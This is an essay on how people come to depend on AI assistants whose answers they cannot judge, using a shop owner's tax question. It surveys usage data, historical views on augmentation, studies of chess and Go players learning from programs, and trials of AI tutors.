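# Depending on AI systems whose competence users cannot judge: the promise of augmented thought and its risks

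## What it means to depend on a system one cannot judge

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out written tasks in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. People use assistants to think, learn and decide, often in fields they know little about, where they cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, a term that goes back to John Hardwig. It means believing something because another person or a system says so, without having, or being able to assess, the grounds for it.

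Suppose a shop owner with no training in accounting asks an AI assistant whether she can deduct the cost of a second-hand van, which she drives for deliveries during the week and for her family at weekends. Within seconds, the assistant replies in four clear paragraphs that she can, and explains what share to claim and where to enter it. The answer may well be correct, but it may also rest on another country's rules or a rule that changed last year, or treat the van as an everyday expense when the law requires her to spread the cost over several years. She can't tell whether it is right, and if she asks for reasons, she can't judge those any better. She won't necessarily find out by filing the return either, since tax offices accept most returns without looking closely, and an objection may come years later or never.

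### Using, relying and depending

"Relying on AI" covers several different situations in everyday speech, and the shop owner could be in any of them.

She uses the assistant when its output is one part of work she does herself, as when it drafts a letter to a supplier and she strikes out the paragraph she dislikes. She relies on it when she acts on the output without redoing the work, as when she copies the deductible share straight into her tax return. She may still have alternatives then, such as phoning an accountant, but once those are gone she depends on it. Suppose she stopped paying an accountant two years ago, never learned the rules herself, and could not file at all if the service shut down a week before the deadline. To find out whether somebody depends on a tool, one has to ask what would happen if it went away, which is a separate question from how good it is and whether the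 user can tell.

Plenty of dependence is harmless because the user would notice a failure. An accountant with four hundred returns to finish by the end of the month depends on her tax software, but she would notice a figure that was out by a factor of ten. The shop depends on its card reader, and everyone at the till knows when it breaks. The shop owner's dependence on tax advice is different because she would not notice a failure. She is in trouble only because she both depends on the advice and cannot judge it. If she had asked about the van out of curiosity, with an accountant already preparing the return, she would have been just as unable to assess the answer, but a mistake in it would not have affected her taxes.

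She could scrutinise the four paragraphs all evening and still not know whether they were right, so her problem differs from what the researchers Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender", which is adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own reasoning. She could not have assessed a human accountant's advice either, but the accountant would have had a qualification and could have been held responsible.

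A user can sometimes trust a system without knowing how it works. Few people who press the square-root key on a calculator could explain how it gets the result, but they can trust it because its competence (how reliably it gives right answers on a given kind of question) is narrow and long established. It performs a small set of operations, very many people have checked them, and a calculator that multiplies one pair of numbers correctly will multiply the next pair correctly too. The user still has to choose the right calculation, since the calculator will add up the wrong column just as accurately, but she doesn't have to check the arithmetic.

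A general assistant offers no such warrant. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues class these systems as "multifunctional" cognitive artifacts. They point out that a phone or laptop is versatile because it runs many different programs, whereas a single language model translates, summarises, writes code and answers questions about history. Its competence therefore varies from question to question, and two questions that seem similar to the shop owner, one about printer ink and one about a van with mixed use, may differ a good deal in difficulty. Ten correct answers about invoices are only weak evidence that the answer about the van will be correct.

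### How an assistant arrives at its answer

The assistant runs on a large language model, a neural network with a very large number of adjustable weights. Heersmink and colleagues describe how developers train the network on enormous quantities of text, much of it from the web. At each step the network predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training procedure adjusts the weights to reduce the difference between that prediction and the actual next token. After enough repetitions the model can continue almost any text plausibly, and it answers a question by producing one token, adding it to the text and predicting again. Training rewards likely continuations, which are often true because much of what people write is accurate, but they can also be false. In March 2023 Heersmink asked ChatGPT for the date of the Mona Lisa and got 1802, while Google's highlighted answer gave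 the correct date, 1503. Current assistants can search the web and work through intermediate steps before replying, and they rarely get such an easy question wrong, but when they do make mistakes, the sentences still read well.

A network with only this training makes a poor assistant, since it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typically, a rater compares two answers to the same request and marks the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict which answer a person would prefer, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on that prediction. This stage accounts for a good part of what makes assistants pleasant and useful, but the result also depends on what the raters could recognize. A rater who knows tax law will mark down a wrong answer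 about the van, but one who doesn't will probably prefer the clearer and more assured answer, and training will then reinforce clarity and assurance whichever answer was right. Developers hire specialists for some subjects and can often have a computer check answers in mathematics and programming, but most advice about a particular person's affairs has no comparable automatic check.

Users should aim for calibration, which means that their confidence in an answer matches the chance that it is right. Heersmink and colleagues think that language models generally answer accurately but that users will still struggle to calibrate their trust. Most people know nothing about the data or the algorithm, and the conversation runs so smoothly, with a machine that writes "I" and takes follow-up questions, that some come to trust it as they would a person. The paper is a philosophical analysis of 2023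 chatbots, so it gives a reason to expect miscalibration but does not measure its extent.

### Who uses assistants, and for what

Many other people use chatbots, as the shop owner does. ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), a summary of an interview with the company's Adam Fry, puts ChatGPT at 1.2 billion weekly users in November 2026, with about a fifth as many search-like queries as Google. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February, found that about half use chatbots and roughly a quarter use them daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the exact share of users as 49%, up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed the wording of its question in between. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* reports that 42% of adults search for information with a chatbot,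 38% of employed adults use one for tasks at work, 20% get medical advice and 10% get emotional support.

OpenAI publishes statistics on a monthly sample of a million messages from personal ChatGPT accounts, which a language model sorts by topic. According to Rijo's (2026) analysis of these data, *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, writing tasks fell from 34.1% of messages in July 2024 to 21.4% in September 2026, and work-related messages fell from 51.6% to 32.2%. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and health questions, is now the largest category at 28.1%. Requests for information make up about another fifth, according to Southern's *ChatGPT Data* (2026), so close to half of these messages ask for advice or facts. People can judge a draft letter by reading it, at least if they know what they wanted to say. Advice is often harder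 to judge, because people tend to ask for it when they don't know enough themselves. The sample omits company accounts and the coding agent Codex, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges, so it probably understates business and technical use.

Questions like the one about the van are common. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* draws on 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in American panel between July 2025 and June 2026. Health was the largest subject, at 10.2%. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8% of conversations, and 53% of those concerned the person's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation, or about one in twenty-four of all conversations. Users rarely checked answers within the political conversations: they asked for evidence in 0.22% of them and brought in an outside source in 0.36%. These figures miss anyone who looked up an answer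 in another window, so they give only a minimum for how often people check.

We can learn little from people's own reports about whether the answers are good. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) found that nearly everyone who consults chatbots about health considers the information helpful, and that some use it to work out their own diagnoses. The shop owner would also call her four paragraphs helpful. In Census Bureau data from June 2025, presented in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 35% of respondents reported that their household used AI to find information, but only 14% trusted what it found. In the same survey, some 4.5%, about 12 million people, had used AI instead of hiring a person, which is closer to dependence.

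Counting messages shows use, and perhaps reliance, but it can't show who would be stuck without the assistant. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, people send 50% more messages a day and have tried twice as many kinds of task. This may reflect deepening reliance, but the second measure is a running total that cannot fall, and the sample leaves out people who sent nothing in their first 28 days.

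### Weizenbaum's warning

This worry is about fifty years older than today's chatbots. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning the user's statements back into questions. It disturbed him how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he turned to the large systems that governments and companies were building their work around. Many programmers had added to these systems over the years, and the original programmers had often left, until nobody could state the rules by which a system reached its results. In Weizenbaum's account, people had brought in these systems to help with decisions, and the systems had become indispensable even though their users no longer understood them. *The Limits of Computation* takes up this account in connection with ChatGPT. Weizenbaum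 had already complained in 1972 that no human being was any longer responsible for the machine's output.

Weizenbaum's explanation of how a computer becomes indispensable, which Nicholas Carr quotes in *Eliza's world*, fits the shop owner quite well. An institution builds so much around the machine that it can no longer remove it without wrecking the rest. Similarly, she needed an assistant to file her taxes only after she had arranged her affairs around having one.

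Weizenbaum's case differs from the shop owner's in one respect. He complained that nobody understood the program. Nobody fully understands a language model either, but an accountant could tell whether its answer about the van was right without knowing anything about neural networks. Understanding a program also does not guarantee understanding what it produces. *What computers shouldn't do*, a University of St Andrews lecture slide on Weizenbaum's views, gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue: one may know how it works and still not know why it made a particular move against Kasparov. So the shop owner might gain little from seeing how the program works and a lot from access to somebody who knows tax law.

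In a passage that the blogger Natalie reproduces, Weizenbaum also observed that eloquence can make poor logic seem as brilliant as the wording. He took comfort in the computer as a "merciless critic" that eloquence could not sway. He was thinking of computers that read programs, decades before computers could write eloquent prose for people to read.

### A hope and a fear

The hopeful claim about AI assistants is that they can work as augmentation, meaning that they extend what a person can think or do instead of doing the work for her. They might help her reach ideas she would never have had alone, and they might bring patient individual teaching to people who have no teacher. There is clearly demand for the teaching, since tutoring makes up roughly a tenth of ChatGPT messages, according to figures summarised in United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About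 ChatGPT Use*. If the hopeful claim is right, the shop owner should know more about deductions after asking her questions, and she should handle her next purchase better without the assistant.

People may come to depend on assistants faster than they gain ways to judge them, and may lose some of the ways they had. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance is justified "calibration debt". They suggest that each satisfactory answer raises reliance a little, while serious failures are too rare to bring it back down. They also argue that the worst failures weaken people's ability to notice and correct mistakes. The paper is a perspective piece with schematic curves, so this mechanism is a hypothesis. It would gain support if people kept accepting an assistant's answers as often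 where it is weak as where it is strong, or if their own skill declined with use. It would matter much less if something other than the user's judgement could reliably catch the errors.

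## How AI tools could extend human imagination

The hope that computers could improve people's own thinking is older than Weizenbaum's warning. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960), the American psychologist Licklider based this hope partly on a record of his working hours in 1957. He found that about 85% of the time he counted as thinking went on preparing to think: looking things up, calculating, plotting graphs or telling an assistant how to plot them. When he compared six experiments on how well people understand speech through noise, he spent several hours converting the figures because no two experimenters had defined their measure of noise in the same way. He then saw the answer in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he chose what to work on largely by whether the clerical part was feasible.

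When J. C. R. Licklider published "Man-Computer Symbiosis" in 1960, computers could solve only problems that somebody had fully worked out beforehand. Licklider wanted them to help while a person was still working out what the problem was, by exposing flaws in the reasoning or turning up something unexpected. People would set the goals, propose the hypotheses and judge the results, while machines would turn the hypotheses into models, test them against data and draw the graphs. He conceded that machines might eventually outdo the brain at most things, and guessed that the partnership might last 10, 15 or 500 years before then.

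This arrangement leaves the judging to the human. It suited Licklider because he was an expert and knew what the graph meant once he saw it. The shop owner lacks that expertise, so she could ask her assistant for many tables about vans and still not know whether the deduction was allowed.

In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) named the idea and broadened it. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's ability to approach a complex situation, understand it as far as she needs to, and solve its problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. He imagined an architect using a computer to design a building on a steep hillside. The architect enters the walls and floors, looks at the building from the road above, and checks whether the sun will blind passing drivers. The computer works out that one window will throw a strong reflection onto the road between 6 and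 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about it.

Engelbart thought that people already owe most of their abilities to "augmentation means", which he sorted into artifacts, language, methodology and training. A computer is an artifact, but he expected better machines to change language too, by which he meant the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols she uses to think with them. He therefore treated the trained person and her tools as one system, and he doubted that intelligence limited anyone's effectiveness. If he was right, a tool could make someone more capable by giving her new concepts, and she would keep part of the improvement when she wasn't using the tool.

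### From a font tool to a new way of thinking

*Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) describes how machine learning could supply such concepts. Its main example is a tool for designing fonts.

A letter on a grid of 64 by 64 pixels takes 4,096 numbers to describe. Carter and Nielsen used a neural network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, that draws the letter from 40 numbers called latent variables. To reproduce so many fonts from so few numbers, the network had to learn regularities in how letters are built. Changing the 40 numbers produces other fonts, including some that were not in the training set.

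Hardly anybody could design a font by adjusting 40 unlabelled numbers, so the tool also needs an interface that turns them into something meaningful. The user picks some bold fonts and some that are not bold. The tool averages the 40 numbers within each group and subtracts the second average from the first to get 40 differences, called the "bolding vector". It then adds a multiple of this vector to the numbers describing the user's own font and draws the result. The user makes the font bolder by increasing the multiple. She can build other operations in the same way. For instance, she can drag five to ten fonts with serifs (the small strokes at the ends of letters) into one box and five to ten without serifs into another, and then add or remove serifs by degrees.

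Making a letter bold takes skill, because simply adding pixels around the edges of a capital A would soon fill in the enclosed triangle at the top. The font tool keeps the triangle open and the letter legible by lowering the bar and thickening the inner strokes more slowly than the outer ones, much as professional designers do. The network learned this rule from examples, without anyone programming it in, and the interface lets people who have never studied type design use it.

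Finally, after some time with the tool, the user may begin to think of boldness or serifs as quantities she can vary and combine. Carter and Nielsen call a tool of this kind a "cognitive technology", because people absorb its operations and then think with them. They compare it to Photoshop, whose experienced users have thoughts about layers and clone stamps that nobody could have had before the program existed. They also compare it to Descartes's 1637 work showing how to express geometry in algebra.

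They contrast this with "cognitive outsourcing", where the computer serves as an oracle. For example, someone asks it for the best move in a game of Go and it answers. A type designer who outsourced her bold font would get a finished file and learn nothing about bold letters. Most people use chatbots this way when they want a fact or advice, and often that is all they need.

A user can also absorb a false concept. Carter and Nielsen cite work by White on a similar tool for pictures of faces, where adding a "smile vector" also made the faces look more feminine, because more of the women than the men in the training pictures were smiling. Developers can often correct such a bias once they know about it, but finding it takes careful auditing, and nobody knows how to be sure an audit has found everything. The font tool also had faults, such as rough edges and a capital Q without its tail. Anyone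 can see the missing tail, but a biased idea of smiling is much harder to notice for a user who has absorbed it.

Carter and Nielsen support their argument with working demonstrations, but they did not test whether people thought differently about fonts after using the tool. One could test this by taking the tool away and giving people a new problem. If they did better than they used to, they would have absorbed a concept and not just learned to repeat the tool's solutions. Chess and Go are good places to look for this effect because programs play both games far better than any human, detailed records show how people played before and after these programs arrived, and professionals can study with a program but have to play their matches without it.

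### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the program for ideas that human players lack, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. Schut and colleagues compared its network's activity along the best continuation (z⁺) with its activity along a worse one (z⁻). They searched for a vector v, with most of its entries at zero, for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at each step. Such a vector marks something that is more present in the better plan than in the worse one, such as well-placed pieces. They also reversed the inequality to find plans that work by avoiding something.

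This produced many candidate concepts, most of them useless, so the team filtered them twice. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, then tested it on new positions to see whether the concept could be taught. Before this training, the weaker version had to choose the same move as the full program in fewer than a fifth of the positions, and this requirement alone removed 97.6% of the candidates. The team then kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

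The four grandmasters were all current or former world champions. Each tried to solve 12 to 16 puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts. Together the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterwards. Three of them improved from 0 to 5, 4 to 7 and 3 to 5 correct answers out of 12, and the fourth, who had the highest starting score, went from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Their results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

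In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, and only then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn push exposes Black's king, which makes up for the apparently wasted move. White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn is on its original square. Players know each of these ideas separately, but the grandmaster had not thought of combining them here. The grandmaster's score on this concept rose from zero out of four to two out of four.

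The grandmasters were solving new positions, so they can't simply have remembered the answers. But the study was small and had no comparison group that practised without AlphaZero's solutions, and the second set of puzzles might have been easier by chance. Schut and colleagues also suggest that the lesson may have primed the players to look for strange moves in general, although they think this is less likely with grandmasters, who already look for such moves in their work. An answer counted as correct if it agreed with AlphaZero's, which is reasonable given how well AlphaZero plays. The results make it plausible that people, or at least world champions, can absorb a machine's concepts, but they don't show how long the concepts last.

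### What happened to human Go

Go offers far more data. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to enclose more territory. In March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and by 2017 professionals could train with publicly available programs stronger than any human.

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues examined 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a superhuman Go program, to estimate how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning compared with KataGo's own choice. They subtracted that loss from 100, so a move that lowered the chance by three percentage points scored 97. They also recorded when each game first differed from all previous games in the collection, and counted the game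 as more novel the sooner this happened.

The quality of human moves changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016. Novelty rose at about the same time, although one would expect it to fall as the stock of recorded games grows. The two increases were connected, in that new moves improved more than ordinary ones. Before the superhuman programs, the move that first made a game differ from earlier recorded ones was on average about 0.61 percentage points worse than other moves, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, ordinary moves were better by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11, which narrowed the gap to roughly 0.09 points.

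Perhaps the players had just memorised what the programs did. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways:

- They set aside the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves had improved as well.
- Moves 21 to 50 had improved, although 99% of games are already unlike any earlier game by move 21, so there is nothing to recite.
- Players also responded better just after an opponent had departed from the program's line.
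- The rise in novelty hardly changed when the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the earlier record, which should have made any copied moves look old.

This is good evidence that professionals learned something they could use in new positions. It is weaker evidence, as Shin and colleagues acknowledge, that novelty caused the improvement. There was also no comparable group of professionals who went without the programs during these years.

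The change looks smaller over a longer period. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed 118,348 games played between 1600 and 2024. He measured how much the distribution of the first two moves changed from one period to the next, and found a sharp peak in 2018 that disappeared within a few years. The programs introduced no new families of openings, whereas Japanese players had invented many in the early 1930s. Later programs learned without human games and still arrived at openings much like the human ones, which suggests that centuries of players had already found much of what there was to find.

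Beheim measured something different from Shin and colleagues. His main measure covers the first two moves, which leave little room for invention, since eight pairs of moves account for 90% of the games in his collection. A new idea at move 12 would not show up in that measure, though he found a similar brief peak for moves three to five. The programs seem to have helped professionals improve the details of a largely sound tradition.

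### Whether everyone ends up with the same ideas

AI might give each person more ideas but leave people with fewer different ideas as a group. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser made this objection prominent with a 2024 experiment in which about 300 people wrote very short stories, some with the option of getting ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories by people with access to AI ideas as more novel and enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But those stories were also more alike than the stories people wrote alone.

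The effect depends on how people encounter the AI's ideas. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked more than 800 people to think of unusual uses for everyday objects after seeing examples from earlier participants, some replaced with ideas from ChatGPT. People who saw many AI ideas were no more creative individually, but the group's ideas became more diverse. These participants saw AI ideas mixed with human ones and had to come up with their own, whereas the writers in Doshi and Hauser's experiment asked for an idea and could build their whole story on it.

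In two experiments in 2025, Kumar and colleagues had a total of 1,100 participants practise creative tasks with a model that gave answers, a model that coached them, or no AI. Everyone then worked alone. Help from a model could improve results during practice, but people who had received it tended to do no better afterwards than those who had practised unaided, and sometimes did worse. This is consistent with their having received answers without absorbing a concept. However, the sessions were short, whereas Go professionals spend years studying with their programs.

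But Go players, who did learn, also began to play more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021, focusing on the standard eight-move sequences players use to settle a corner of the board. The four most popular sequences had made up 8% to 13% of the total for about 15 years. After the first public release of a superhuman program in February 2017, their share rose to as much as 37%. One sequence that professionals had almost never played soon accounted for 18.7%.

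Choi and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared shares of all sequences, which rises when a few sequences dominate. It rose from about 0.005 to about 0.05. One divided by the index gives the equivalent number of equally popular sequences, which fell from about 200 to about 20 in professional play.

This fits with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found, because a game can begin with the most fashionable sequence in every corner and still, as a whole, be one that nobody has played before. But it undermines the reply that outsourcing makes people alike while augmentation leaves them different. The professionals could play what they had learned without help, but they had all learned much the same thing because they had studied with similar programs.

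A better reply is that sameness does no harm where one answer is better. The new corner sequences were more evenly balanced between the two players than the old ones, which is the purpose of a standard sequence. Players also spent less time on these sequences and more on the later stages of the game, which nobody can prepare in advance. Similarly, it would do no harm if every shop owner in a country got the same correct tax answer about vans. Losing variety matters more in fiction, or in research, where nobody knows yet which approach will work and a field benefits from people trying different ones. It would also matter for tax if the shared answer were wrong, because everyone would make the same mistake and nobody would have a different return to compare it with.

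Other things besides AI also make people alike. In Beheim's data, the variety of opening moves reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He links the decline to a change in who plays whom, as many small communities of players merged into a few very large ones. But this change can't explain the concentration of corner sequences, which stayed low throughout those years and rose only after the programs came out.

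Carter and Nielsen anticipated the worry that their interfaces would produce only clichés. They distinguish the everyday creativity of a craftsperson, who recombines the best existing practices, from the rarer kind that introduces new principles, as Picasso and Monet did. A model that perfectly reproduces its training data can help with the first kind but can't directly produce the second, since a painting based on new principles would look like nothing in the data. They suggest that designers could add controls that push a model towards less probable outputs, or that users could give it unusual instructions. For example, a program trained to turn outlines of cats into pictures of cats produced a spiral cat when somebody gave it a spiral. Carter and Nielsen also wondered whether a sufficiently powerful model trained on paintings from before cubism might lead someone to discover cubism, though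 in 2017 they considered this far beyond existing models. AlphaZero's bishop move is a modest example of such a discovery, but AlphaZero had no human games to imitate, and winning or losing provided a test of which ideas were good.

### What the learner has to bring

The people who demonstrably learned from these programs were already experts, and the better they were, the more they seem to have learned. Choi and colleagues compared the top and bottom tenth of professional players. By 2021 the ten most common corner sequences made up 66.8% of those the top players used and 52.6% of those the bottom group used, up from about 4% and 2.5% in 2003. Choi and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that a Go program gives a winning probability but no reasons, so players have to work out for themselves why a move is good and how to follow it up, which stronger players can do more easily.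 Schut and colleagues chose world champions for a similar reason. They cite the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn best what lies just beyond their reach, and they expected AlphaZero's ideas to lie just beyond the reach of the very best players.

Some of what a network has learned may be hard for anyone to absorb. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) analysed a different chess network, which plays at grandmaster level. The researchers could detect human concepts such as control of the centre in its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% in the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength. People may still be able to understand the deeper layers, since Schut and colleagues took their teachable concepts from late layers of AlphaZero. But the drop in accuracy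 suggests that people will have to learn such ideas from examples, as the grandmasters did, without familiar words for them.

Unlike the shop owner, Go professionals also get a result at the end of every game. If a player misunderstands what a program has shown her, she will lose games and find out. Someone using the font tool can at least look at the letters. The mechanism Carter and Nielsen describe seems to depend on such feedback, because people learn an operation by trying it and seeing what it does. The consequences of tax advice come years later, if at all.

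A tool can provide some of this feedback if its designers intend it to. In *A Beautiful Mind*, Koon (2025) takes up Engelbart's programme for current AI and criticises "answer machines", which recommend something and then defend it. He argues that tools for reasoning should be "pre-conclusive", meaning that they help a person examine a problem and leave the conclusion to her. Such a tool might give evidence for and against her hypothesis, or let her change the facts of a case and see what happens. In his example, a loan applicant varies the details of her application to find the smallest change that would get it approved. The paper does not test its principles on users, and a person who knows little about a subject may not have a hypothesis to propose.

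Even so, the shop owner could use a tool like this. She could vary the van's price, how much she drives it privately and when she buys it, and watch how the deduction changes, instead of just asking whether she can deduct it. Over time she would probably learn that private use reduces what she can claim and that the law may spread the deduction for a large purchase over several years. She would remember this the next time she bought something for the shop, and she would have better questions for an accountant. But if the tool used another country's rules, she would learn the wrong rules just as thoroughly.

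## How AI tutors could ease the shortage of teaching

A good accountant with an hour a week to spare could teach the shop owner the right rules and notice when she had misunderstood one. Few people have a teacher like that. Pupils generally learn more with their own tutor than in a class, but good tutors are scarce, and each can help only one child at a time. A program that tutored well could help a whole class of thirty at once, because software is cheap to copy.

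The shortage is worst in poor countries. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, a World Bank paper (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025), cites an estimate that about 70% of ten-year-olds in low- and middle-income countries cannot read and understand a text suited to their age. Programmes that teach children at the level they have reached have improved results in India, Kenya, Ghana and Zambia. But these programmes need a lot of staff, and sub-Saharan Africa already has too few teachers.

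Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Tesla, made the same argument when he announced his education company, Eureka Labs, in July 2024. He imagined a student taking a physics course with Richard Feynman beside her, and noted that there are far too few experts who are also patient, gifted teachers to tutor eight billion people. *Introducing Eureka Labs* (Willison, 2024) quotes his plan, in which a human teacher still designs the course and an AI teaching assistant guides each student through it. Karpathy calls this a "Teacher + AI symbiosis", which is close to Licklider's term and division of labour.

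Whether AI tutors could ease the shortage of teaching depends on why tutoring works. A program can copy what a tutor says, such as a well-chosen question or a clear explanation. But if children learn more mainly because an adult they know is sitting next to them and expects them to try, a program that gives the same explanations will not have the same effect.

### Bloom's two sigmas

In 1984 the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom reported that pupils with their own tutor outscored pupils in ordinary classes by an average of two standard deviations. The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely scores spread, which lets researchers compare results from different tests. A gain of two SDs would lift an average pupil to about the 98th percentile. Bloom called the search for an affordable way to achieve this the "two-sigma problem", and developers of AI tutors have cited him ever since.

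Later reviews found much smaller effects. In 2020 Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan pooled 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average effect of 0.37 SD, which would lift the same pupil to about the 64th percentile. In 2024 Kraft and colleagues pooled 265 trials and found that large American programmes, the kind a government might pay for, had only a third to a half of the overall average effect. Bloom's figure came from short experiments by two of his doctoral students, which tested pupils on exactly the material they had been taught. The tutored pupils also had to score higher than the others before moving on, which probably explains some of their gain.

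Even a third of an SD is a large gain for a school programme. But it means an AI tutor could match a typical human tutor and still fall far short of the gain Bloom reported.

### What a tutoring program does in each turn

Suppose a pupil writes ¾ + ½ = 4⁄6. An ordinary chatbot would probably tell her the answer, 5⁄4, and show the working. A tutoring program first tries to identify her mistake, which is adding the top numbers and the bottom numbers separately. It might then ask whether 4⁄6 is more or less than ¾, so that she notices that adding a half has made her number smaller. If she is still stuck, it gives a hint, perhaps asking how many quarters make a half. It holds back the answer until she has tried again, and then responds to the new attempt.

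Developers can get much of this behaviour from a general language model by giving it the right instructions and information. Eedi, a British company with a maths website for schools, gave its AI tutor the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the misconception behind it, so the model did not have to diagnose the mistake from scratch. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin gave an AI physics tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. According to KQED, he also told it to make students try a problem before it revealed the solution.

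Holding back the answer does not always help, though. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 American college students, those who got the answer and an explanation immediately scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a Stanford University review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026), contrasts this result with a Turkish experiment in which high-school pupils who practised with an ordinary chatbot did worse in an exam than those with a hint-based tutor. The Turkish tutor's hints drew on guidance from teachers, whereas the AI wrote the hints in Cao's experiment, so the quality of the hints may matter more than whether the tutor gives them.

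A tutor also decides what the pupil should practise next. Chung and colleagues tested this separately with 770 Taiwanese high-school students on a five-month programming course. All the students used the same AI tutor. Half worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose each problem for the other half based on their progress. The second group scored 0.15 SD higher on a final test without AI, and beginners gained the most. Chung told The Hechinger Report, an education news site, that students usually don't know what they don't know, so they can't ask the questions that would get them the best tutoring. An algorithm that picks the next problem spares them from having to ask. But these students had all volunteered for the course, and many were highly motivated.

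### Measured against human tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial that compared human tutors with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching, in the same job. The trial took place in May and June 2025 with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 at five British schools. Whenever a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, Eedi's website offered help and then repeated the question. Some pupils received a prewritten hint. The others chatted with a tutor, and for each session the website chose at random whether a human would write the messages or LearnLM would draft them for a human to approve, edit or replace.

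Pupils answered the repeated question correctly 65.4% of the time after a hint, 91.2% after a session with a human tutor and 93.0% after a session with LearnLM. But they had just discussed that question, so the first question of the next unit, on a new topic, is a better test of learning. Pupils answered that one correctly 56.2% of the time after hints, 60.7% after human tutoring and 66.2% after LearnLM. The 95% interval for the 5.5-point gap between LearnLM and the human tutors runs from −1.4 to +12.4, so LearnLM may have been no better than they were. The evidence that it outperformed hints is much stronger.

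This was a small trial by two companies with a stake in the result, and the next unit came soon after the help. A tutor also vetted every message, so the trial did not test LearnLM alone. The tutors approved 76.4% of the drafts with at most one or two characters changed, often an emoji. Their most common reason for stepping in was that the model kept asking questions after the pupil had lost patience.

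*AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reported that Harvard physics students learned more than twice as much working alone with an AI tutor as they did in class, and in less time. Each of the 194 undergraduates studied one topic with the tutor and another in class, surface tension one week and fluid flow the next. The class was a demanding comparison because students worked on problems together with feedback from experienced instructors, which generally works better than lecturing. But the trial covered only two lessons, all the students were at Harvard, and the people who built the tutor also ran the test. It shows that a carefully prepared tutor can introduce a topic efficiently to students who are good at studying.

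In a third arrangement, only the tutor uses the AI. Researchers from Stanford worked with FEV Tutor, a company that taught maths online to pupils in a large school district in the southern United States. They gave 388 of its 783 tutors a program called Tutor CoPilot, which reads the recent conversation and suggests what the tutor might say next, such as a simpler question or an example. The tutor can edit or ignore the suggestion. *Human-AI Cooperation to Improve Tutoring in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that 1,013 pupils took part between March and May 2024. With the program, 66% of pupils passed the short test at the end of a lesson, against 62% without it. Among pupils whose tutors had low ratings, the figures were 65% and 56%.

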